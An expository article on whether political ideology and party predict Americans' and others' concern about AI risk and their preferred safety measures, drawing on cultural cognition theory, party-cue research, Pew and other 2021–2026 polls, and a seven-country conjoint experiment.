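# Political ideology, views of AI risk and preferred safety measures

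## What left, right and liberal mean here, and how ideology could shape views of AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. The term covers harms that already occur, such as job loss and surveillance, as well as misuse by criminals or states, loss of human control over AI systems, and human extinction. Political scientists, psychologists and pollsters have studied whether people's politics predict how dangerous they think AI is and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where two parties dominate and "liberal" has an unusual meaning, so findings about Democrats and Republicans may not hold in Germany or Japan.

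### Left, right, liberal and libertarian

Left and right cover at least two disagreements. The economic one is about how far the state should tax, spend and regulate. The cultural one is about how much weight to give family, religion and nation against social change. The left favours more state action in the economy and is more open to social change, while the right (conservatives, in American usage) favours markets and tradition. Many people agree with the left on one question and the right on the other. A churchgoing trade unionist, for example, may be left on economics and right on culture.

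Both disagreements came up when interviewers asked Americans in 1960 what made one party more conservative than the other. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) reported in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that the fullest answers dealt with acceptance of change or resistance to it, with the welfare state and free enterprise, and with the federal government's power over states and individuals.

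In American politics a "liberal" is someone left of centre, but in political philosophy it is someone who puts individual liberty first and holds that anyone who wants to restrict it, above all a government, must justify doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) dates the split to the early twentieth century. By then "new" liberals had begun to doubt that markets were stable, trusted democratic governments more, and thought that property rights entrenched unjust inequality. Classical liberals kept the older view that private property is part of liberty, or its best protection. The American sense comes from the new liberalism. An American conservative who defends free speech and free enterprise can therefore be a liberal in the philosophical sense, and a European party with "Liberal" in its name is often pro-market.

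Libertarians take classical liberalism furthest and would limit the state, more or less, to protecting people's rights and property. That puts them with the right on economics, but they also object to governments enforcing traditional morals, and on that issue they often side with the left.

### Party, self-placement and values

Researchers measure a person's politics in three ways, and news reports tend to treat the results as interchangeable. Partisanship is whether someone considers themselves a Democrat, a Republican or neither. Self-placed ideology is where they place themselves on a scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Researchers infer values from people's responses to statements that mention no party or label. For instance, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan asks Americans whether they agree that "The government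 interferes far too much in our everyday lives."

People can call themselves liberal or conservative without holding a well-defined ideology. In the 1960 interviews, 37% of respondents could attach no meaning to the liberal–conservative distinction, and only 17% gave an answer that Converse counted as broad. Most of the rest thought it was about spending or saving money. Those figures are more than sixty years old, and party and ideology now go together far more closely. But Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could separate the two because Donald Trump had made both conservative and liberal statements on policy. Self-described conservatives were among the people most likely to accept his position, whether it was conservative or liberal. So if a poll finds that conservatives worry less about AI, the cause might be conservative values or loyalty to a leader, and how respondents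 label themselves can't, on its own, show which.

### Believing in a danger and choosing a remedy

How dangerous someone thinks AI is and what they want done about it are separate questions. One person may fear that AI will kill millions and still oppose a federal AI agency, because they trust the government even less. Another may find talk of extinction silly and want strict rules to protect jobs. A safety measure is any rule or practice meant to reduce AI risk, and these are the main ones under debate:

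- Disclosure rules oblige developers to publish safety plans, test results or serious incidents.
- Audits let outside experts test a system or inspect the company that built it.
- Licensing makes a developer get government permission before it trains or releases a powerful system.
- Liability lets people whom an AI system has harmed sue its developer or operator.
- Use restrictions forbid particular applications, such as face recognition by police.
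- Compute controls track or limit the chips that large-scale training needs, including their export.
- A pause halts work on the most capable systems for a time, or until developers meet stated conditions.
- A ban would forbid a kind of AI outright. The usual target is superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
- A treaty commits several countries to common limits.

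Pre-emption is a federal law or order that stops US states from enforcing their own AI rules. It determines who may adopt safety measures but is not one itself. The measures also require different institutions. Existing courts can handle liability, while licensing needs a regulator and a treaty needs foreign governments to cooperate. A person's position on markets could easily be a good predictor of their view of licensing but a poor predictor of their view of liability.

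People sometimes judge whether a danger is real by whether they like the proposed remedy. Kahan and his colleagues gave two groups a newspaper article about a scientific report that found humans were warming the planet and that the consequences would be catastrophic. The articles were the same except that the scientists called for stronger anti-pollution rules in one and more nuclear power in the other. People with individualist or hierarchical values were more likely to believe the findings when the remedy was nuclear power, though the remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. Likewise, people who hear about AI risk only from advocates of regulation may let their opinion of regulation affect whether they believe the risk is real.

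### Why unrelated opinions cluster

In American politics, a person's view on gun control is a fair guide to their view on climate change, though the two aren't logically connected. Converse called this constraint, meaning how well we could predict a person's other attitudes if we knew one of them. Little of it comes from strict logic. For example, it is inconsistent to want higher spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, but Converse noted that the Americans who wanted more welfare services were also keener to cut taxes.

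He thought that most constraint was social. A small number of people assemble ideas into packages, and everyone else learns "what goes with what", usually without learning why. The packages could have been different. By 1964 temperance looked like a natural cause of the small-town right, but about eighty years earlier the movement had had important allies on the urban left. The Shakers, a celibate sect that withdrew from the world much as the Amish did, prized technological progress and built a prototype of the washing machine. Attachment to tradition does not by itself make people suspicious of machines, and the same may be true of AI.

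If people learn the packages from others, constraint should be weak among those who pay little attention to politics. Converse compared the answers of 1958 congressional candidates with those of a national sample. In the table, 0 means that knowing one answer does not help predict another, and 1 is the strongest possible link.

| Average association | Candidates for Congress | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
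| Among domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Among foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Even the candidates' consistency may come less from reasoning than it seems to. Coppock and Green (2022) looked for a stricter kind of constraint, in which a change in one belief forces a change in others, and did not find it in their elite sample either. One of their experiments suggests that political elites hold matching opinions partly because other people criticize them when they don't.

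Converse's argument implies that, while few people have learned which view of AI "belongs" to their side, politics and opinions about AI will be loosely tied among the general public and more closely tied among activists and officials. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) make a similar argument in *Conditional Values*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, using provisional survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries or territories. Optimism about science and technology was among the leading predictors of a favourable view of AI in every national sample. Secular reasoning was a less consistent predictor, associated with favourable views in one cluster of respondents and, on weaker evidence, with unfavourable views in another.

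### Values as a filter on danger

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people choose which dangers to worry about according to the kind of society they want. Calling an activity dangerous invites restrictions on it and blame for those who engage in it. In their "cultural theory of risk", people differ along two dimensions, from individualism to solidarity and from hierarchy to equality. Individualists play down environmental dangers because belief in them leads to restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists do so because warnings about these dangers cast doubt on the people in charge. Egalitarians accept the warnings easily because they already resent industry as a source of inequality.

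Kahan's version, cultural cognition, adds a psychological mechanism. People depend on their group for status and esteem, so they unconsciously keep their factual beliefs in line with the group's. His closest precedent for AI is an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 80% of Americans knew little or nothing about it. Among participants who received no information, people with opposed values judged the technology similarly, but among those who read balanced arguments for and against it, they split. A statistical model estimated that, after reading the arguments, 86% of hierarchical individualists but only 23% of egalitarian communitarians (Kahan's name for the solidarity side) thought the technology's benefits outweighed its risks.

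If the same holds for AI, people should roughly agree at first and then divide as they learn more, with the egalitarian left more worried than the individualist right. Careful thinkers should divide too. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Kahan's research group, reports that the people most disposed to deliberate reasoning were the most polarised on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. A gender gap in worry about AI should also shrink once researchers account for values. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, the gender gap in concern about environmental risks disappeared when Kahan's team accounted for the extreme scepticism of white men with hierarchical values.

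Who delivers a warning should matter as well. Kahan's team showed 1,500 Americans arguments for and against the vaccine for HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer, and attributed them to invented experts whose values were easy to guess. Opinion polarised further when each side heard its expected argument from an expert who seemed to share its values, and polarised less when the experts swapped arguments. A warning about AI from a conservative pastor might therefore persuade conservatives more than the same warning from a progressive academic would.

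In the vaccine study, hierarchists and individualists saw the greater danger because they associated the vaccine with premarital sex and state mandates. If people come to associate AI with pornography and broken families rather than business innovation, the theory would predict more worry on the right. Kahan accepts that what a danger means in a given place depends on history. That is sensible, but the theory can then fit almost any poll unless someone specifies in advance what AI stands for.

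Using Kahan's scales to explain views on regulation is also somewhat circular. His individualism scale includes the item "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money", so we would learn little from finding that people who agree with it oppose AI regulation. The scales are better suited to studying beliefs about danger. Kahan built them for US samples and suspects they would perform poorly in translation.

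### Following the party

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what position supporters should take. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) reports four studies in which participants judged a social policy. Their attitudes depended almost entirely on where they believed their party stood, which outweighed both the policy's content and their own ideology. They denied that their party had influenced them but thought it influenced other people.

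If party cues drive opinion on AI, Republicans and Democrats should hold similar views while their leaders are silent or divided, however much their values differ. A gap should open after leaders take sides, and close or reverse if the leaders change their minds. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while urging people to think harder had no measurable effect. A poll question that explains what an AI audit involves should therefore produce a smaller partisan gap than one that mentions only who proposed it.

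Timing is probably the best way to tell whether values or party cues explain a divide. Cues are an unlikely cause if the divide appears before party leaders have said much, while a divide that follows a leader's reversal is hard to attribute to values. How much people know offers a rougher test. Barber and Pope found that poorly informed respondents were among the most likely to accept Trump's cue, whereas cultural cognition theory predicts the sharpest division among the most reflective people (who need not be the best informed about politics). The two mechanisms can also work together. In Cohen's fourth study, the party's position changed what participants assumed the policy would do and how moral it seemed. Many people may therefore learn from a leader's statement what their values are supposed to imply.

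### AI ethics and AI safety

Even the names of the research fields can work as cues. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Olle Häggström (2024) says AI ethics and AI safety differ mostly in emphasis. AI ethics deals mainly with issues raised by existing systems, including bias and social justice, misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. AI safety deals mainly with AI that could rival humanity for control. Its central concerns are existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, and alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals or values that people intend.

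AI ethics and AI safety became separate camps largely through a quarrel over attention. Two open letters in the spring of 2023 put extinction in the headlines, which led to a surge of complaints that such talk distracted from present harms. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, finds that calls for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. He cites two early studies that count against the complaint about distraction, though he regards neither as conclusive. In one, AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of 2023. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of tackling the problems that ethicists study.

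Bias and social justice are familiar themes of the American left, while concern about human extinction is not obviously tied to either party. But if pollsters ask only whether people are worried about AI, someone who fears discriminatory hiring software and someone who fears a takeover by machines will both say yes.

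## How far left and right differ in their concern about AI

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked that kind of general question since 2021. It asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The wording has hardly changed, so the series is the best record of how the parties' views have shifted. The one exception listed in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) is from November 2021, when Pew opened the question with a short explanation of what AI programs do.

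In that first survey, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed within two points of that level since.

Republicans were at first clearly more worried about AI than Democrats. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the gap at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that by June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it. The gap closed because concern rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. The Democratic share had been 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while the Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023, which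 implies it was 59% that year.

Cultural cognition theory does not easily explain why Republicans were more worried at first, since under that theory the two sides should start out in rough agreement. It fits the later rise in worry among Democrats better. Party cues are not an obvious cause of the early gap either, because AI was hardly a campaign issue in 2021. The gap may have been partly due to who was president, as people may be more pessimistic about where a technology is heading when the other party governs. Joe Biden was in office for the 2021 and 2023 surveys and Donald Trump for the 2025 one.

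Age explains little of the change. In 2023, 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 42% of those under 30, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). By 2025 the figures were 56% and 47%. Young Americans lean Democratic, so this would have pushed the parties together. But the parties don't differ much in age. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analysed a large sample of workers in which Democrats averaged 42 years old and Republicans 46. That difference is too small for a ten-point narrowing between young and old to produce a 14-point swing between the parties.

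In Pew's latest survey, from June 22–28, 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. McClain and Park break that figure down by age but not by party.

### Conservatives and consequential AI

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five studies of people recruited online, and the results were in the same direction as Pew's early surveys. In the first study, 400 people read a short introduction to AI, including warnings about job loss and about machines that might turn on humans. They then rated from 0 to 100 how risky it would be to rely on AI and how comfortable they would feel.

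Socially conservative participants were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases or drives cars, and with AI in general, but the links were weak. A person one standard deviation more conservative than average (more conservative than roughly five people in six) was about a fifth of a standard deviation less comfortable with driverless cars. Social conservatism on its own accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort.

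Castelo and Ward think conservatives are less comfortable with AI because they see it as riskier. Conservatives rated medical AI and driverless cars as riskier, and conservatism no longer predicted comfort after the analysis accounted for those ratings. If so, conservatives should trust AI less only when a mistake would matter. In the second study, 417 people rated how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatism predicted lower trust for the 21 tasks that a separate group had rated as consequential, such as flying a plane, but not for the six inconsequential ones, such as recommending music. However, the link was tiny (a standardised coefficient of −0.04), and the regression appears to treat each person's ratings as if they came from different people, which makes a weak link look more certain than it is.

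The third study is more convincing. Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to judge either a driverless car or a music recommender, and conservatives saw more risk than liberals in the car but not in the recommender. They also tried to persuade conservatives with an argument for AI in healthcare that appealed to patriotism, tradition and purity, but it did no better among 188 conservatives than one about fairness and care.

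The pattern may reverse when little is at stake. In *Swipe right*, Paul, Mohanty and colleagues report six studies with 1,548 participants in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept AI recommendations of films, music and recipes. They think this is because conservatives prefer consistency, and people generally expect these systems to suggest more of what they already chose.

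NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, summarises the American evidence as showing that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose oversight of it. The studies it cites are from 2021 and 2023. Castelo and Ward's participants decided whether they would hand a task to a machine, usually a car or a diagnostic tool. Survey respondents in 2026 are more likely to be thinking of chatbots and layoffs. Castelo and Ward also measured conservatism, whereas most later polls report only party affiliation.

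### A 12-point gap and "no significant effect"

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that by April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. They also found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. The researchers nonetheless described the two parties as "of one mind" on regulation. Majorities of both wanted it, and party had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age.

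A gap of 12 points and no effect of party sound contradictory, but both can be true.

First, the gap is too big to be an accident of who happened to answer. UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025) gives the fieldwork dates as April 4–9, the sample as 1,000 people and the margin of error as 3.7 points. It gives no sample size for each party, so suppose there were 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays through chance alone, would then be:

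√(0.66 × 0.34 / 400 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 400) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

The gap is about three and a half times that. If the parties really agreed, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand polls.

That formula assumes a simple random sample, but pollsters lose some precision when they weight respondents to match the population. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of 3.1 points, and the published margin is 3.7, so we should multiply the standard error by about 1.2. That raises it to 4.1 points, and the true gap probably lies between 4 and 20 points. With these percentages, the gap would still be statistically significant if the poll had reached only 180 people in each party. The seven-point gap on the threat to humanity, however, could well be due to chance, because its adjusted standard error is about 4.2 points.

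The regression compares a Democrat and a Republican who have the same ideology, as well as the same race, education and so on. Here is an invented public in which ideology does all the work:

| | Want strict regulation | Share of Democrats | Share of Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 70% | 65% | 5% |
| Moderates | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Conservatives | 50% | 5% | 65% |

Support among Democrats is 0.65 × 70 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.05 × 50 = 66%. The same sum for Republicans gives 54%. Both match the UMass figures exactly, yet party makes no difference here once ideology is taken into account, because a conservative Democrat and a conservative Republican are equally likely to want strict regulation. A regression that included ideology would correctly find no separate effect of party, even though left and right still differ in their support.

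The overlap between party and ideology also makes the estimate for party less precise, because that estimate depends heavily on the few people whose party and ideology don't match. If the two correlate at 0.7, say, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.7²), or about 1.4. The party effect would then have to exceed 11 points to be statistically significant, and the poll could easily miss a real effect half that size.

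Controlling for ideology makes sense for testing whether party loyalty matters beyond ideology, which was close to what Barber and Pope wanted to know about Trump's supporters. But it also removes much of the difference between left and right, which is what we are trying to measure. Eichen and colleagues give no estimate for ideology, so we can't tell from their result how much of the 12 points it accounts for.

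Bloom and Makridis interpret a similar finding more carefully. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly, but the gap disappeared after controlling for education, industry and occupation. They treat these controls as an explanation of why Democrats use AI more. In their sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans.

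### The surveys of 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults. In the first, from February 17 to March 20, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative. In the second, from June 16 to July 19, 41% and 36% did. The standard error of the second survey's five-point gap is about 3.7 points, based on its 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans and Annenberg's allowance for weighting. Neither gap is quite significant by itself, and the second only weakly confirms the first because most respondents took part in both surveys.

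The parties were much further apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the first survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought it had, as did 80% and 58% in the second. These are gaps of 24 and 22 points, though ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes the partisan gap on regulation as shrinking to almost nothing. Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, which is unusual in American politics.

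Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, and Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans in every one. The gap was widest on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm, and narrowest on medical research, where 17% and 13% did. The figures were 66% and 50% for jobs, and 66% and 57% for children's safety online. The same people answered several of these questions, so 13 gaps in the same direction are weaker evidence than 13 separate polls would be. Still, the Republican lead of 2021 does not appear in any of these results.

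Two polls on the pace of AI found quite different gaps between the parties. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled from September 24 to 28. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans in that poll said AI was developing too fast.

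Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were closer together on what the government should do about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. But Republicans were more likely to put a high value on economic growth and on competing with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to put a high value on limiting environmental damage.

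Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten said neither would. An NBC News poll of registered voters from February 27 to March 3 similarly found that 33% thought both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). In a Fox News poll of April 17–20, where nearly everyone picked a side, Democrats led by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. Apparently, many partisans either don't yet have a party position on AI to follow or don't find their party's position persuasive.

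### How much depends on the question

People who tell Pew they are "more concerned than excited" about AI are comparing two feelings. Someone who is both very worried and very excited would probably answer "equally both", as 37% of Americans did in June 2026. The UMass question about humanity's future leaves out AI's benefits, so the same person could readily agree with it.

Whether people say AI is developing "too fast" depends partly on what they think would be lost by slowing down. A person may think AI is dangerous and still want it to develop quickly so that the United States has it first. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). That difference alone could make Republicans less likely to say "too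 fast" than Democrats who are equally worried about AI.

Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little partly measures opinion of the administration, which was Republican in 2026. Pew's question about confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has the same problem, and the more sceptical party switched from Republican to Democratic between 2024 and 2026.

The partisan gap over a single danger can look different depending on whether a survey asks how likely it is or how much it worries people. Bloom and Makridis report that 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. In Annenberg's early 2026 survey, 35% of Democrats but only 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or hours to AI. The samples differ, since Annenberg's includes people without jobs,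 but the comparison suggests that Democrats may worry more than Republicans about job loss even though both groups consider it about equally likely.

One way around these problems is to look at how answers to the same question changed over time. Pew's question about concern allows this, as does a question in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 17–23, 2026, the figures were 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

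The table puts the main results in order of fieldwork. A plus sign means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Fieldwork | Source | Answer | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jul.–Aug. 2023 | Anderson and Bishop, Pew | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Apr. 2025 | Eichen and colleagues, UMass | AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | +7 |
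| Apr. 2025 | Eichen and colleagues, UMass | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Jun. 2025 | Anderson and Bishop, Pew | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Feb. 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues, Pew | Little or no confidence in AI companies | 65% | 53% | +12 |
| May–Jun. 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| Jun.–Jul. 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | +5 |
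| Jun.–Jul. 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Sep. 2026 | Pointer, AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

Wording explains much of the spread in the last column, but not the difference between YouGov and AP-NORC. "Advancing too quickly" and "developing too fast" mean almost the same thing, but one gap is 5 points and the other 22. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the difference. With 400 respondents per party in each poll, the two gaps would be about three standard errors apart. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three substantive answers, while some of YouGov's respondents did not. But a missing "not sure" option could only have raised the share answering "too fast", and among Republicans that share was 12 points lower in the AP-NORC poll than in YouGov's.

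Two explanations remain. The difference may come from method, since pollsters vary in how they recruit people and whether they count leaning independents as partisans, and these choices could easily shift a party's figure by several points. Or Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer. In those four months the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump dismissed calls for more regulation because he wanted the United States to keep its edge over China. If Republicans were following him, their figure would be expected to fall while the Democratic one held steady or rose, as happened between the two polls. But different organisations ran the polls, and only a repeat by one of them could separate a change of mind from a difference in method.

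Democrats probably did become the more concerned party, by a small margin. Wording can't explain the disappearance of the Republican lead, because Pew asked the same question in 2023 and 2025, and the new Democratic lead in distrust of AI companies also appeared on an unchanged question. Fox News polls lean the same way. Balara (2025) reported in December that both Democrats and liberals were more likely to favour a slower pace. On general questions about harm, though, the Democratic lead is only about five to seven points, so any one poll might miss it. Gaps of 20 points or more appear when people are also judging the government or, in the AP-NORC poll, the speed of development, so those gaps don't measure the difference in how dangerous Democrats and Republicans think AI is.

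## What predicts the safety measures people prefer

Democrats and Republicans differ only slightly in how dangerous they think AI is, and most people in both groups want more regulation. But "regulation" could mean a national law, an industry code or a treaty, and polls seldom make people choose among them. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people to choose, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Left–right ideology made little difference to what people chose. How risky they thought AI was and whether they favoured international cooperation mattered more.

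### Choosing between proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature separately. Every proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
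- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each feature has two options, which makes eight possible proposals. Respondents saw two proposals at a time, said which they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. They did this for nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about AI's benefits and dangers in that field.

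The main results are marginal means, which measure how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaged over the other features. People had to pick one of each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. They preferred government authorities to technology firms by about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same amount.

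The 12-point gap understates how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. If both put safety first, for example, one safety proposal won and the other lost whatever the respondent chose, so these pairs pull the average towards 50%. Only the other 57% could produce the gap. Before rounding, the marginal mean for safety was 6.25 points above 50%, so its share of the direct contests was:

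50 + 6.25 / 0.57 ≈ 61%

In other words, when one proposal put safety first and the other put innovation first, people chose safety about three times in five.

Respondents could not choose to leave AI unregulated. A libertarian who disliked both proposals still had to pick one and could object only through the ratings. Such objections were probably not common, since even the less popular options had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. A more serious limitation is that the proposals mentioned no downsides to safety measures, such as lost growth, higher prices or a rival country pulling ahead. They also named no party or politician, so respondents had no party cue to follow.

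The table gives the gaps in percentage points, calculated from the regressions for each country. A minus sign means people preferred the second option.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
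| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Five of the country figures could be due to chance: the safety gaps in India and China, the government gaps in India and South Africa, and the American gap between international and national rules.

Americans preferred safety more strongly than the seven-country average. They leaned slightly towards government over firms and on average had no preference between national and international rules. The regression for the United States predicts that, against proposals picked at random, Americans would choose safety-first national rules made by the government about 60% of the time and innovation-first national rules made by technology firms about 40% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg regard the second as close to current American policy.

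Preferences also depended on what the AI was used for. In the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and firms, but they favoured government by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare. The preference for international rules was strongest in warfare, at 5 points. People favoured safety by 12 to 14 points in all three fields.

### What ideology did and did not predict

Before analysing the data, Lundgren and Tallberg registered a prediction that people on the left would favour government rules more strongly than people on the right. The difference was modest, and ideology did not strongly predict preferences on the other two features either.

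The survey's measure of ideology covers only economics. It averages answers to three questions: whether incomes should be more equal, whether businesses should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments or individuals are responsible for making sure people are provided for. Someone with left-wing economic views would count as left on this scale even if they were culturally conservative. The survey had no questions about religion, family or party, so its data cannot show whether cultural conservatives want different safety measures from cultural progressives.

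Ideology was also a weak predictor of whether people wanted regulation at all. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.3. With country, age, education, income and several attitudes held constant, people on the left scored only 0.13 points higher than people on the right. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who thought the reverse. The differences by age and education were about as large. People aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35, and the most educated group scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated.

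Perceived risk had a clearer effect on what people wanted regulation to do. People had a stronger preference for safety over innovation if they saw AI as risky, thought its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally. This is not very surprising, since worrying about a technology and wanting protection from it are nearly the same attitude. Economic ideology adds little to the prediction of this preference.

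Internationalism is more informative because the question about it did not mention AI. Respondents rated their agreement that their country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. People who agreed preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed had essentially no preference between international and national ones. Internationalists were also more likely to say that AI requires regulation, with a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.11 for perceived risk and 0.02 for ideology. Part of the correlation for internationalism may come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement, because both questions used the same agree–disagree scale. Still, attitudes to cooperation between countries may predict someone's view of AI regulation better than attitudes to taxes and ownership do.

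Preferences also differed by social position. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. In the usual American debate, by contrast, advocates of faster innovation generally want the government to do less.

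### Could the average hide an American divide?

Lundgren and Tallberg combine all seven countries when they report how ideology related to preferences. Their results for the United States cover the three features but don't separate left from right, so American liberals and conservatives could disagree in ways the pooled figures don't show.

A fairly large disagreement between the American left and right could go unnoticed in the pooled results, because Americans made up 14% of the sample. If the American left preferred safety by 10 points more than the American right did, and left and right agreed everywhere else, the pooled difference would be about 1.4 points. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, because the standard error of the comparison is about 1 point.

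Judging by the American averages, the right probably preferred safety to innovation too, though perhaps less strongly than the left. The American sample as a whole preferred safety by 17 points. If half of the sample was on the left and half on the right, the right would be indifferent only if the left preferred safety by about 34 points. That gap would be one and a half times the British gap, which was the largest of any country.

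The averages leave much more room for disagreement about who should make the rules. Government's average lead of 3 points could arise if the left preferred government by 15 points and the right preferred firms by 9. Similarly, Americans may show no overall preference between national and international rules because hardly anyone cares, or because two large groups want opposite things. Lundgren and Tallberg note that Americans were fairly evenly spread on internationalism, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

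### Are there pro-AI and anti-AI camps?

Flanders and Nungsari's preprint on 24 countries or territories used a much broader measure of people's politics than a three-question economic index. They took 243 survey items on values and social position, including religion, family, immigration, redistribution and trust in institutions, and had an algorithm group people with similar answers. They left attitudes to AI out of the sorting, then looked at whether each group thought AI was good or bad for humanity. If opinions about AI belonged to broader world views, some groups should have been overwhelmingly favourable and others overwhelmingly hostile.

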